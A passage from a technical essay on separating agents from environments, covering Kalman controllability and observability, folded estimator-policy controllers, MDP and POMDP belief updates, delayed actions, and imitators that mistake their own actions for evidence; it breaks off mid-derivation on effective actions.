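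*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* argues that a limit on size excludes lookup tables. Even with the most efficient encoding, a table grows with its number of entries, so with enough entries it becomes longer than a program that computes the function. A limit on size can also turn a difference in structure into a difference in behaviour. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* defines a lookup table policy as a finite table plus one default action for all unlisted inputs. With the 2,047 rows above, a default of "off" is wrong after eleven cold readings, and a default of "on" is wrong after eleven warm ones. *Behavior versus structure* gives this kind of failure as a reason to care about structure, since agent-like structure would carry over to other inputs even where agent-like behaviour on some inputs needn't.

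Identifying agent behaviour also requires an interface. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, a system shows agent behaviour if its presence makes the world's trajectory differ from the "default" one, and the behaviour is more agentic the more specific the target it hits. The joint update map alone doesn't determine that default, just as it didn't determine how the room would respond to the heater's unused "high" setting.

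## How control theory separates state, input and output

Control engineers usually build an agent for an environment that already exists, so their standard model starts with the environment. They call it the *plant*, and they call the agent the *controller*. For a plant that is linear and keeps the same rules over time, the model is a pair of equations:

x′ = Ax + Bu

y = Cx + Du

The letters here are control theory's own. The plant's present state is x and its next state is x′. The controller's action u is the plant's input, and the plant's output y is the controller's observation. Each of these can be a list of several numbers, and A, B, C and D are matrices (fixed tables of coefficients):

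- A gives the next state that the present state would lead to without any input;
- B gives the effect of the input on the next state;
- C gives the contribution of the state to the output;
- D gives the contribution of the input to the output in the same step.

A chemical reactor should stay at a set temperature, and x is its deviation from that temperature in degrees. Without control, the deviation grows by a fifth at each step. A heating and cooling unit adds u degrees, and a thermometer measures the deviation. The next deviation is then x′ = 1.2x + u and the output is y = x, so A = 1.2, B = C = 1 and D = 0. In continuous time, the rate of change dx/dt replaces x′, but most of the algebra below stays the same.

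Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, treats the state as an abstract quantity that nobody can measure directly, whereas inputs and outputs have concrete physical meaning. The question is then how much of a system one can identify from the relation between its inputs and outputs.

### Controllability and observability

Kalman's answer depends on two properties, both of which let us describe the state in any coordinates, such as the sum and difference of two temperatures instead of the temperatures themselves.

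- A system is *controllable* if no choice of coordinates splits the state variables into two groups such that neither the inputs nor the first group affects the second.
- A system is *observable* if no choice of coordinates splits them such that the second group affects neither the outputs nor the first group.

Suppose one device heats or cools two rooms. At each step, room 1 keeps half of its deviation from the outdoor temperature and room 2 keeps 0.8 of its deviation. If the device acts only on room 1, it cannot affect room 2. If it acts equally on both rooms, the system is controllable, even though it has only one input. Starting from zero, inputs u and then v produce deviations of 0.5u + v and 0.8u + v, and choosing u and v suitably can make these any two numbers. This works because the rooms lose heat at different rates. If both kept half, their deviations would stay equal whatever the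 device did.

Similarly, a thermometer that reads only room 1 gives no information about room 2, but one that reads the sum of the two rooms' deviations makes the system observable. For example, if the heating is off and the thermometer reads 2 and then 1.3, each room's deviation must have been 1 at the first reading.

For a system with n state variables, Kalman gives a test for each property. The system is controllable if the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has n linearly independent columns. It is observable if the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has n linearly independent rows. So controllability depends only on A and B, and observability only on A and C.

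If we remove u and y, only x′ = Ax remains, and the definitions of controllability and observability no longer apply. The two heating arrangements and the two thermometers combine into four systems with the same A. One is both controllable and observable, one is neither, and the other two have one property each. A does affect the minimum number of inputs needed for controllability. For example, two rooms that both keep half of their deviation need at least two. But A alone doesn't determine whether the actual inputs make the system controllable.

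The equation for a system with its controller running also doesn't show whether the system is controllable. If the reactor's controller receives the exact deviation and sets u = −0.5x, the deviation follows x′ = 1.2x − 0.5x = 0.7x and shrinks toward zero. A tank that loses 30% of its deviation at each step without help, and has the same controller but a disconnected cooling unit, also follows x′ = 0.7x. The reactor is controllable, and its deviation would grow without the controller, while the tank is uncontrollable because its controller has no effect.

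An engineer needs to know whether a system is controllable because that determines what feedback can achieve. In discrete time, deviations die away if the *eigenvalues* of A, the factors by which A multiplies the state along certain directions, all have a size below 1. Kalman states, for continuous time, the theorem that feedback from the state can produce any set of eigenvalues if and only if the system is controllable. In the reactor, the feedback u = −Kx changes the eigenvalue from 1.2 to 1.2 − K, which can be any number, whereas in the tank the eigenvalue stays at 0.7 whatever K is.

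### What input-output behaviour leaves open

Changing the coordinates of the state changes the matrices but not the behaviour. If z = Tx for some invertible matrix T, then

z′ = TAT⁻¹z + TBu and y = CT⁻¹z + Du.

Measuring the reactor's state in half degrees, for example, gives z = 2x, z′ = 1.2z + 2u and y = 0.5z. In both descriptions, a single input of 1 produces the later outputs 1, 1.2, 1.44 and so on. With one state variable, these outputs are cb, cab, ca²b, …, so they determine a and the product bc, but not b or c separately.

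Kalman shows that, for systems whose rules don't change over time, any two minimal state descriptions with the same input-output behaviour differ only by a change of coordinates. The input-output behaviour determines only the part of the system that is both controllable and observable, which is the smallest system with that behaviour. Kalman compares this with Moore's theorem that a finite machine has an essentially unique reduced form, and concludes that the two theorems concern the same abstract facts. A change of coordinates corresponds to renaming a machine's states.

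This reduction can eliminate the state entirely. Kalman's example is an electrical network with an inductor and a capacitor, where the input is the applied voltage and the output is the current. If the components match in a certain way, the voltage affects only the sum of the two state variables, while the current depends only on their difference and the voltage. If the network starts at rest, the difference stays at zero and the current is always proportional to the voltage, as it would be in a single resistor, which needs no state.

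The part of a system that an input-output description leaves out can still cause trouble. Kalman considers an analog computer whose program includes a redundant, unstable part that doesn't affect the output. Noise disturbs that part, and the disturbance grows, at first invisibly, until it exceeds the range in which the computer works properly. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, traces a number of inaccurate stability analyses to descriptions that cover only inputs and outputs. Such a description is complete only if the system is both controllable and observable.

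### When both sides respond at once

Control engineers call the immediate effect of u on y *direct feedthrough*. A plant with D = 0 is a Moore machine, and one with D ≠ 0 is a Mealy machine. Kalman's basic definition leaves D out, and he says that including it requires only minor changes. This is true for a single system, but when systems are connected in a loop, feedthrough can prevent a joint update map from existing.

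Suppose the plant outputs y = x + du and the controller responds in the same step with u = −ky. Substituting the action gives

(1 + kd)y = x.

If 1 + kd isn't zero, the observation is y = x/(1 + kd) and the action follows from it. But if k = 2 and d = −0.5, the equation becomes 0 = x, which has no solution for y unless x is zero, in which case every y is a solution. The pair of Mealy machines in the Fibonacci example failed for the same reason.

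When there is a unique solution, both signals can drop out of the state equation. A plant with x′ = ax + bu then follows

x′ = (a − bk/(1 + kd))x.

The fraction k/(1 + kd) equals 1 both for k = 1, d = 0 and for k = 2, d = 0.5. A controller that responds twice as strongly (k = 2 instead of 1) can therefore produce the same state trajectory if the plant's feedthrough d is also different.

Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, call a loop *well-posed* if its internal signals have exactly one value for every combination of states and outside inputs. One can eliminate these signals and write state equations for the pair of systems if and only if the loop is well-posed. For two linear systems with feedthrough matrices D₁ and D₂, where each output is added to the other's input, this requires I − D₁D₂ to be invertible, where I is the identity matrix. With the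 minus sign in u = −ky, the condition becomes 1 + kd ≠ 0. The loop is always well-posed if D₁ = 0 or D₂ = 0, that is, if at least one of the systems is a Moore machine. In one of their ill-posed loops, each output would have to equal the outside input of the *next* step, which is impossible in a causal system.

The same problem arises in simulation software. MathWorks' *Algebraic Loop Concepts* describes a loop made entirely of components with direct feedthrough, which forces the program to solve an equation at every time step. Real devices take some time to respond, so a solution to the equation may not describe what they do. Suppose a slight lag makes the loop repeatedly replace y with x − kdy while x barely changes. For k = 2 and d = 1, the equation has the solution y = x/3, but starting from y = 0, the successive values are x, −x, 3x, −5x, and they never settle. A joint update map can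 therefore exist mathematically and still be wrong about a device with a small delay.

### An estimator and a policy in one controller

Controllers rarely receive the plant's exact state. The reactor's thermometer might make small errors, for instance, which the equations above ignore. A common solution is to give the controller an estimate x̂ of the state and let it act on that. For a plant with D = 0, the two parts are

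- an estimator, x̂′ = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂);
- a policy, u = −Kx̂.

The terms Ax̂ + Bu are the plant model's prediction of the next state. The difference y − Cx̂ is the actual observation minus the expected one, and the matrix L determines how much this error corrects the estimate. The correction can work because the inputs and outputs of an observable system are enough to recover its state, as Caltech's *Output Feedback* explains.

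If the model matches the plant, the error e = x − x̂ follows a simple rule. Subtracting the estimator's equation from the plant's gives

e′ = (A − LC)e.

The plant's state follows x′ = (A − BK)x + BKe. Since K doesn't affect the error, the eigenvalues of the whole loop are those of A − BK together with those of A − LC. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) concludes that an engineer can choose K and L independently, which is known as the separation principle. The principle guarantees stability but not good performance. In *Designing MPC controllers by reverse-engineering existing LTI controllers* (2011), Hartley and Maciejowski warn that a fast estimator and a good K don't necessarily combine into a good controller.

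The estimator uses the controller's own action as an input. Substituting u = −Kx̂ removes it:

x̂′ = (A − BK − LC)x̂ + Ly, with u = −Kx̂.

This is a Moore machine with state x̂, observation y and action u. (Hartley and Maciejowski also describe a version in which the current observation affects the current estimate, which makes the controller a Mealy machine.) The substitution keeps the readout and doesn't change the controller's behaviour, but it combines the plant model, the estimator and the policy, which were previously separate, into a single matrix.

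With one state variable and b = c = 1, the update function is x̂′ = (a − K − L)x̂ + Ly. Consider two designs:

- Design I has a = 1.2, K = 0.5 and L = 0.4;
- Design II has a = 1.245, K = 0.625 and L = 0.32.

In both, a − K − L = 0.3 and KL = 0.2. If both start with an estimate of zero and receive the same observations, they run as follows.

| Step | Observation | Estimate, Design I | Estimate, Design II | Action of both |
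| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.32 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.416 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.156 | 0.1248 | −0.078 |

The two designs produce the same actions for every sequence of observations. Design II's estimate is always 0.8 times Design I's, which is a change of coordinates, and its larger K compensates. The behaviour fixes only two numbers, 0.3 and 0.2, but a design has three parameters (K, L and a). So for any nonzero K, setting L = 0.2/K and a = 0.3 + K + 0.2/K gives a design that acts the same way.

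Knowing the plant narrows down K and L but doesn't determine which is which. If a = 1.2, then K + L = 0.9 and KL = 0.2, so K and L are 0.5 and 0.4 in one order or the other. The loop's eigenvalues are 0.7 and 0.8 either way. With K = 0.5, 0.7 comes from the policy and 0.8 from the estimator, and with K = 0.4 they swap. *Control design and gain-scheduling using observer-based structures* (Alazard, 2012) shows that this ambiguity is typical, because each permissible way of dividing the loop's eigenvalues between policy and estimator gives a different reconstruction. Alazard recommends giving the fast eigenvalues to the estimator and those closest to the plant's own to the policy. For the reactor, both rules give K = 0.4 and L = 0.5. The rules are sensible for someone who needs a usable reconstruction, but they aren't evidence of what the original designer did, and they give the wrong answer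 if the designer used Design I.

Sometimes there is no reconstruction of this form in real numbers. Alazard's example is a continuous-time plant that accumulates its input, with a controller that requires K + L = 2 and KL = 2. No two real numbers satisfy both equations, because two real numbers that sum to 2 have a product of at most 1, but the controller still stabilises the plant.

A less restrictive kind of estimator removes this obstacle. According to *Sample Complexity for Evaluating the Robust Linear Observers Performance under Coprime Factors Uncertainty* (2022), any stabilising controller is equivalent to a fixed policy matrix with some dynamic estimator, or to a fixed estimation matrix with a dynamic policy. I think the existence of such a decomposition is therefore weak evidence that a controller contains an estimator in any interesting sense, because the same controller could be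 described as having a simple policy and a complicated estimator, or the other way round.

### Changing one part of a folded controller

The folded version does everything the original did as long as nobody modifies the controller. The two versions differ when an engineer wants to change K alone.

Suppose the reactor uses Design I and the engineer wants gentler heating and cooling, with K = 0.3 instead of 0.5. With the parts separate, the update coefficient a − K − L becomes 0.5 and the loop's eigenvalues become 0.9 and 0.8, so deviations still die away. An engineer who has only the folded equations might change the readout to u = −0.3x̂ and leave the update function alone. The loop is then

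x′ = 1.2x − 0.3x̂

x̂′ = 0.4x + 0.3x̂

and its larger eigenvalue is about 1.04. The reactor's temperature now runs away, with the deviation eventually growing by about 4% per step. The update coefficient 0.3 still contains the old K, so the estimate allows for cooling that no longer takes place.

Raising the coefficient from 0.3 back to 0.5 repairs the controller, but the correction depends on the design. The change from 0.5 to 0.3 is a 40% cut, and the same cut in Design II lowers K from 0.625 to 0.375 and raises the coefficient to 0.55. The two controllers behaved identically before the change but differently after it, so the engineer couldn't have worked out which correction to make from even a complete record of their earlier behaviour.

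A similar problem arises if the plant doesn't fully carry out the action. Suppose the reactor's deviation and its estimate are both 4 degrees, and Design I sets the cooling at 2 degrees, but the unit can deliver only 1. The next deviation is 1.2 × 4 − 1 = 3.8. An estimator with a separate input for u can use the delivered cooling, and it also predicts 3.8. The folded update gives 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8, because it includes the full 2 degrees of cooling. Alazard lists being able to include such limits in the prediction among the advantages of keeping the estimator's structure.

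His other reasons concern the meaning of the state. If x̂ estimates a physical quantity, engineers can use it to monitor the plant and to give a new controller a sensible starting state when they switch controllers. Aircraft and rockets also need different controllers for different flight conditions, and engineers often interpolate between them. The result depends on the coordinates of the controllers' states. For example, Design I behaves the same if its state is −x̂ instead of x̂ and the signs of L and K are reversed. Averaging the coefficients of these two equivalent controllers gives L = 0 and K = 0, so the resulting controller's output is always zero.

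Hartley and Maciejowski recover an estimator and a policy from existing controllers so that they can replace the fixed K with *model predictive control*, which repeatedly optimises a sequence of future actions subject to limits on the plant. The new controller matches the old one as long as no limit applies. When a limit does apply, details of the estimator that had no effect on the old controller's output begin to affect the new controller's actions. Engineers have to choose those details themselves, because the old controller's behaviour doesn't determine them.

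## How reinforcement learning separates state, observation and action

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from rewards. The standard model of its environment is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP, which consists of:

- a set of states s and a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), which give the chance of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s;
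- a reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores each step with a number.

The letter s now stands for a state of the environment, not for an observation as in the definition of a Moore machine. *Reinforcement Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, assumes that the agent at first knows only which states and actions exist, so it has to discover P and R by acting. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) leave out the reward in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* because they study agents that imitate an expert, who needn't be maximising any reward.

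A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In an MDP the agent observes the state itself, so it needs no memory, like the one-state thermostat. Rosas and colleagues give the matching condition on the interface, which is that the probabilities of the next outcome depend only on the current outcome and action.

### Folding a policy into the environment

Once the policy is fixed, we can average over the actions:

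P_π(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s, a).

The result is a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. It is the stochastic counterpart of the joint update map, and its table also contains only states. Rewards are averaged in the same way, and *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) calls the chain with its averaged rewards a Markov reward process "recovered" from the MDP and the policy.

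Different MDPs can give the same chain. Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, one of which has a charger, and receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in the charging room. It has two actions, "stay" and "go", and it chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. In process A, each action does what its name says. In process B, the controls are broken, and the robot changes rooms with probability 0.5 whichever action it takes. The chance of changing rooms is

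- in process A, 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5;
- in process B, 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The two chains are identical, and so are the rewards along them. We can use them to calculate the coin toss's expected total reward, which is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 from either room if each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before.

The *value* of an action is the expected total if the robot takes that action now and then goes back to tossing the coin. The table gives these values in the charging room, and the best total any policy can reach. Process C is process A with the two labels swapped, so that "stay" moves the robot and "go" doesn't.

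| Process | Chance of changing rooms | Value of "stay" | Value of "go" | Best total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 10 |
| B | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 10 |

In process A, a robot doubles its total reward by going to the charger and staying there. In process B, its actions make no difference. In process C, the policy that is best in A earns nothing from the charging room after the robot leaves it, because "stay" takes the robot out and "go" then keeps it out. So the chain determines the value of the policy that produced it, but not the values of the actions, which are needed to learn a better policy.

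Storing the action in the state keeps the three processes distinct. The combined state is the pair (s, a), and its transition probabilities are P(s′|s, a) π(a′|s′). When the agent is in the charging room and the stored action is "stay", process A always leads to the charging room, process B leads to each room half the time, and process C always leads to the other room. Summing over a′ recovers P(s′|s, a) for every action the policy sometimes takes. According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), a model can learn the effects of actions from logs of this kind if the logs cover the relevant states and actions, the agent sees the full state, and no unobserved factor affects both the action and the outcome.

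If a log contains only the rooms, someone who knows P can sometimes infer the missing actions. *Action Inference by Maximising Evidence* (2023) does this for demonstrations without recorded actions, using a world model trained beforehand with actions as inputs. The true sequence of actions is the most likely one if the environment is deterministic and only one action could have caused each transition, as in process A. In process B, every sequence of actions is equally likely. The method depends on P(s′|s, a), which P_π leaves out.

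### Hidden states and beliefs

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent doesn't see the state. It receives an observation o with probability O(o|s′, a), which depends on the state it has just reached and possibly on the action. The agent's *belief* b assigns a probability to each state, and after each step Bayes' rule gives the next belief:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′, a) Σₛ P(s′|s, a) b(s).

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by its total over all s′ so that the probabilities sum to 1. The sum over s predicts the environment's state after the action, and the factor O corrects that prediction using the observation. The estimator in the previous section also predicts and then corrects, but it uses a single estimate instead of probabilities.

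Suppose the robot works properly, as in process A, and its belief assigns probability 0.9 to the charging room. Its sensor reports the right room 80% of the time. The robot takes an action, and the sensor then reports "charger".

| Action | Predicted chance of charging room | Chance after the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Go | 0.1 | 0.31 |
| Coin toss, result forgotten | 0.5 | 0.80 |

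For "go", the charging room gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and the other room gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. These sum to 0.26, so the updated probability of the charging room is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. The old belief and the observation are the same in all three rows, so the update needs the action as an input too.

Some agents can manage with the prediction alone. *Agents Modeling the World*, from the same textbook, describes *dead reckoning*, in which a robot estimates its position only from its own movements. Errors from slipping wheels and inexact wheel sizes accumulate until the estimate is useless, unless observations correct it. The section also says that in most control problems an agent can't first settle on the best model of the world and then choose the best action for it. A belief avoids committing to one model by giving each possible state a probability, and the usual way to solve a POMDP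 is to look for a policy that maps beliefs to actions.

If this policy π is deterministic, we can substitute the action out of the update. Writing f(b, a, o) for the belief given by Bayes' rule, define

f_π(b, o) = f(b, π(b), o).

The new function takes only a belief and an observation. Leaving out the action loses no information while the agent runs, because b and π determine the action. Biehl and Virgo use this substitution to turn the solution of a POMDP into a Moore machine whose states are beliefs, with f_π as its update function and π as its readout. As with the folded controller in the previous section, f_π has the old policy built into it, so changing the readout alone would give wrong beliefs.

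If the policy is instead randomised, for example by a coin toss, the robot's belief doesn't determine its action, so it has to remember the result until the observation arrives. The last row of the table shows what happens if it forgets. The probability of 0.80 is correct for someone who doesn't know how the coin fell, but a robot that remembered would have 0.97 or 0.31. In Biehl and Virgo's version of a Moore machine, the update can be random but the readout must be deterministic. A randomised policy fits this format if the machine draws its next action during the update and stores it. The state is then a pair (b, a), and the readout returns a.

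### Actions that are still pending

Sometimes an action takes effect only after a delay of d steps. The environment's present state and the agent's new action then don't determine the odds of the next state, because the environment is still executing an older action. With a one-step delay, the robot in the charging room will leave if "go" is pending and remain if "stay" is pending, whatever it chooses now. The room by itself is therefore no longer a state in the sense used here.

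The usual remedy is to store the pending actions. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) defines an augmented state that consists of s and the last d actions, which we can write as (s, a₁, …, a_d) with the oldest first. In each step:

1. The environment executes a₁, and P(s′|s, a₁) gives the odds of s′.
2. The remaining actions move up one place.
3. The newly chosen action joins the end of the queue.

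The reward for the step depends on s and a₁, so the new choice doesn't affect it. The result is an ordinary MDP with |S|·|A|ᵈ states, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions in the original problem and d is the delay. With 10 states and 4 actions, a delay of 3 gives 10 × 4³ = 640 states, and a delay of 10 gives more than ten million.

Delayed observations lead to the same construction, with an augmented state that holds the last state the agent has seen and the d actions it has taken since. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the construction to Bertsekas (1987) for delayed actions and to Altman and Nain (1992) for delayed observations. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) cites a 2003 proof by Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht that the two kinds of delay are equivalent if the delay is constant. *Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves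 that a policy produces the same Markov reward process whether it acts without delay on the augmented MDP or with delay on the original one.

The queue affects what happens next, so we couldn't drop it even if nobody wanted a record of the agent's actions. This differs from the converted Mealy machine, where only the readout used the stored action. We can sometimes compress the queue, though. If P is deterministic, s and the queue determine the state in which the new action will take effect. The agent needs only this future state to choose the action well, so its policy has to distinguish only 10 cases instead of 640.

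### An agent's own action as evidence

The belief update treats observations and actions differently. An observation counts as evidence, because the update raises the probability of states that make that observation more likely. The action only selects which transition and observation probabilities apply, and the formula has no factor for how likely the agent was to choose it. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) describe this as the normal practice in control theory and reinforcement learning, where actions are indexes that select a distribution rather than random variables.

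A *sequence model*, such as a language model, treats actions as random variables. It learns one joint distribution over a whole sequence of actions and observations, and predicts each item from all the earlier ones. This works well for predicting what somebody else will do, but Ortega and colleagues show that it can go wrong when the model's predictions become the agent's actions.

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and each arrangement has probability 0.5. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, without being told the location of the prize, learns that each box is chosen half the time and that the choice always wins. Now an imitator uses the model to choose. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks at random and happens to pick box 1. If it treats this pick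 as the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | pick 1) = (1 × 0.5)/(1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

The agent's belief has moved from 0.5 to certainty before it has opened a box, and picking box 2 would have made it just as certain of box 2. It actually wins half the time.

The mistake is to include the probability that an informed expert would have picked box 1. With θ for the hidden arrangement, the two ways of updating on an action a and a later observation o are:

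- action as evidence: P(θ|a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a|θ) P(o|θ, a);
- action as intervention: P(θ|do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o|θ, a).

The notation do(a), from Judea Pearl's theory of causation, means that something outside the model sets the action, which cuts the link from θ to a. Under the second rule, the imitator's belief stays at 0.5 until it opens the box. Ortega and colleagues sum this up by saying that an agent can't learn from its own actions, "but only from their effects".

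We can't tell from the joint distribution alone which rule to use. Suppose an assistant waits for the agent to pick a box and then puts the prize in it. The probabilities are the same as before, since prize and pick coincide and each box comes up half the time, but now picking box 1 determines where the prize is. A model of the folded sequence must therefore represent which items are actions and also what influenced them. Ortega and colleagues suggest treating x and do(x) in practice as two different symbols. Three binary items then have 4³ = 64 possible histories instead of 8, because each item can take either value and can come from the agent or from outside.

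If the agent can see θ, the two rules agree, so the problem doesn't arise in a fully observed MDP. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) counts an action as an intervention only if the agent's control signal sets a variable independently of its usual causes. The paper predicts that this condition will hold when a language model calls a program or writes to a database, and fail when the supposed intervention is rephrasing a prompt to the same model.

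### Imitators that repeat themselves

The delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues also consider a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25, and an expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose an imitator starts by giving each arm a 0.2 probability of being the best, then pulls arm 2 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, it should lower its probability for arm 2 to about 0.08. If it counts the pull as evidence, it raises that probability to 0.33. This is because the expert is six times as likely to pull arm 2 if that arm is the best than if another is, while a loss on arm 2 is only three times as likely if another arm is the best. If the imitator keeps counting its pulls as evidence, each further loss on arm 2 doubles that arm's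 odds against each of the others.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty pulls for each rule. When the imitators treat their actions as evidence, two of the three settle mostly on a wrong arm. When they treat their actions as interventions, all three try several arms and then concentrate on the best one. Three runs are weak evidence, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, tested many versions of the same problem with 100 trials of 2,000 pulls each. In some versions, imitators that treated their own pulls as the expert's repeated their first choice on every later pull and succeeded a fifth of the time, no better than chance. Swamy and colleagues call this *latching* and cite earlier reports of it in driving systems that kept repeating a steering, braking or acceleration command.

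They also found that a small change in the noise could switch an imitator from complete failure to matching the expert. This may be because a wrong belief grows when actions shift the odds more than results do, and shrinks when results shift them more. In Ortega's version, each repeated pull of a wrong arm multiplies the odds that it is the right one by 6 through the action alone, while the result divides them by about 1.7 on average (the geometric mean of three losses for every win), so the wrong belief grows. If the results were right 95% of the time instead of 75%, they would divide the odds by about 14, and the imitator would eventually switch arms. An expert that makes more mistakes also helps, because its choices carry less information for the imitator to misread.

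Several remedies exist, and they differ in what they require:

- Ortega and colleagues let the imitator act, then ask the expert what it would have done in the same situation, and train the imitator on that answer. This requires an expert who is available during training.
- Swamy and colleagues prove that methods which train on the imitator's own interactions can match the expert's average performance in the long run, provided that the history eventually reveals the hidden context and early mistakes are recoverable.
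- Vuorio and colleagues first let the imitator explore, and learn from this how to infer the hidden variable from the environment's responses. They then apply the inference to the expert's recordings, so they need access to the environment but not to the expert.

Ortega and colleagues had left open how to learn the right policy from recordings alone. Vuorio and colleagues show that this is possible in principle if the hidden variable stays fixed within each recording and every pair of state and action occurs infinitely often. The transition probabilities and the expert's policy can then be inferred from each recording, but the proof needs infinitely many recordings of infinite length. If a self-driving car learns from drivers who have heard a forecast of ice, it may take its own high speed as a sign that there is no ice. Vuorio and colleagues explain that this kind of error does little harm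 if the car can soon tell the road's condition, but a lot if most of the evidence comes from the drivers' choices.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, describe a language model that is asked about a research paper whose author it can't identify. It guesses "Maxwell", then treats its own guess as information. They also describe a related failure in which the hidden variable is the agent's own future behaviour. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners start with a heart. A model trained on these players and asked to act like a winner therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time, although it would win every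 time if it started with a diamond.

Retraining the model on its own games corrects this. The model now always wins after a diamond, so the share of winners who start with a diamond rises. Under Douglas and colleagues' retraining rule, the odds of a first diamond double each round, giving probabilities of 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9. In their general analysis, repeated retraining also removes the delusions about hidden observations, because the training data come to reflect what the model's own actions are evidence of, rather than what an expert's would be.

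### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) includes the agent in the probability model. It studies agents that predict both their observations and their own actions, and deliberately use one as evidence about the other. These agents' hypotheses are about "universes", each of which describes the agent and its environment jointly. Actions and observations remain explicit in this model, although it looks like a joint update map.

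Meulemans and colleagues' main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of the same program. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that follows *causal decision theory* treats its choice as an intervention, so it holds the other's choice fixed and defects. An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* conditions on its choice, so it expects its copy to choose the same way and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues consider evidential reasoning rational for agents that are part of the world they model, because agents with a common origin or similar training tend to act alike.

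This conflicts less with the example of the boxes than it seems to. The imitator went wrong because it used statistics about an informed expert to interpret its own uninformed guess. An agent with an accurate model of itself would know that its guess was unrelated to the prize, so conditioning on the guess would leave its belief at 0.5. In the example of the two copies, the correlation holds for the agent's own choices, and accurate self-knowledge doesn't remove it. The two sides still disagree about whether a correlation that the choice doesn't cause should count as a reason for choosing. Both need the action to be a separate variable, because one side intervenes on it and the other conditions on it.

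### Beliefs without outputs

Biehl and Virgo apply these ideas to a machine from the outside, using the two tests described earlier. The test for beliefs needs only the machine's update function, while the test for solving a POMDP also needs its readout. Neither test refers to the machine's actual environment, so the world the machine is interpreted as having beliefs about can differ from the real one.

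Their worked example, a POMDP published by Edward Sondik in 1978, shows how much of the action survives in an update function. The machine switches from action 1 to action 2 when its state m, the probability of the first hidden state, reaches 0.1188. With the action substituted out, observation 1 changes m to

- 15/(6m + 20) − 1/2, for m below 0.1188;
- 9/5 − 72/(5m + 60), for m above it.

Neither line includes an action. But the new belief jumps from about 0.22 to about 0.61 at the threshold, because the two actions affect the hidden state and the observation differently. An observer with only the update function could therefore find the point where the interpretation has to switch from one imagined action to another. These imagined actions still needn't affect the machine's surroundings.

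The payoffs show what the readout adds. Biehl and Virgo list them as rewards to maximise, but the machine's choices fit them only as costs to minimise. For instance, when the first hidden state is certain, the machine takes action 2, which scores 0, instead of action 1, which scores 4. The test for a solution can detect this discrepancy, because reversing the sign of the payoffs changes the optimal policy. The test for beliefs can't, because rewards don't appear in Bayes' rule.

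## Whether actions can be recovered from the joint dynamics

The joint update map has no term for actions, but it determines everything that an agent and its environment do together, so any difference the agent's actions make to the environment must show up in the map. Once we say which part of the state belongs to the agent, we can work out exactly which actions the map contains. This holds even though, as Biehl and Polani (2017) observe in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, a system's transition probabilities completely determine its dynamics, which seems to rule out that anything inside the system acts.

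### Effective actions

Write the joint update map as α: C × E → C × E, where C is the set of agent states and E the set of environment states (X and Y in earlier sections). Let α_C(c, e) be the agent's next state and α_E(c, e) the environment's. Call two agent states c and c′ equivalent if

α_E(c, e) = α_E(c′, e) for every e in E.

Each class of equivalent states is an *effective action*, and [c] denotes the class that contains c. The function r*(c) = [c] is a readout because [c] and e together determine the environment's next state.

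In the counting thermostat, the room cools by a degree when m = 0 or m = 1 and warms by a degree when m = 2, whatever its temperature. The effective actions are therefore {0, 1} and {2}, which match "off" and "on", although the dynamics don't supply those names. Adding the idle parity bit gives six states but still two effective actions. The room's response gives us a reason to ignore the parity bit rather than the counter, which we did not have from the update function alone.

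No readout that makes fewer distinctions would work. Suppose the agent influences this environment through some readout r: C → A, so that α_E(c, e) = f(r(c), e) for some function f. If r(c) = r(c′), then for every e

α_E(c, e) = f(r(c), e) = f(r(c′), e) = α_E(c′, e),

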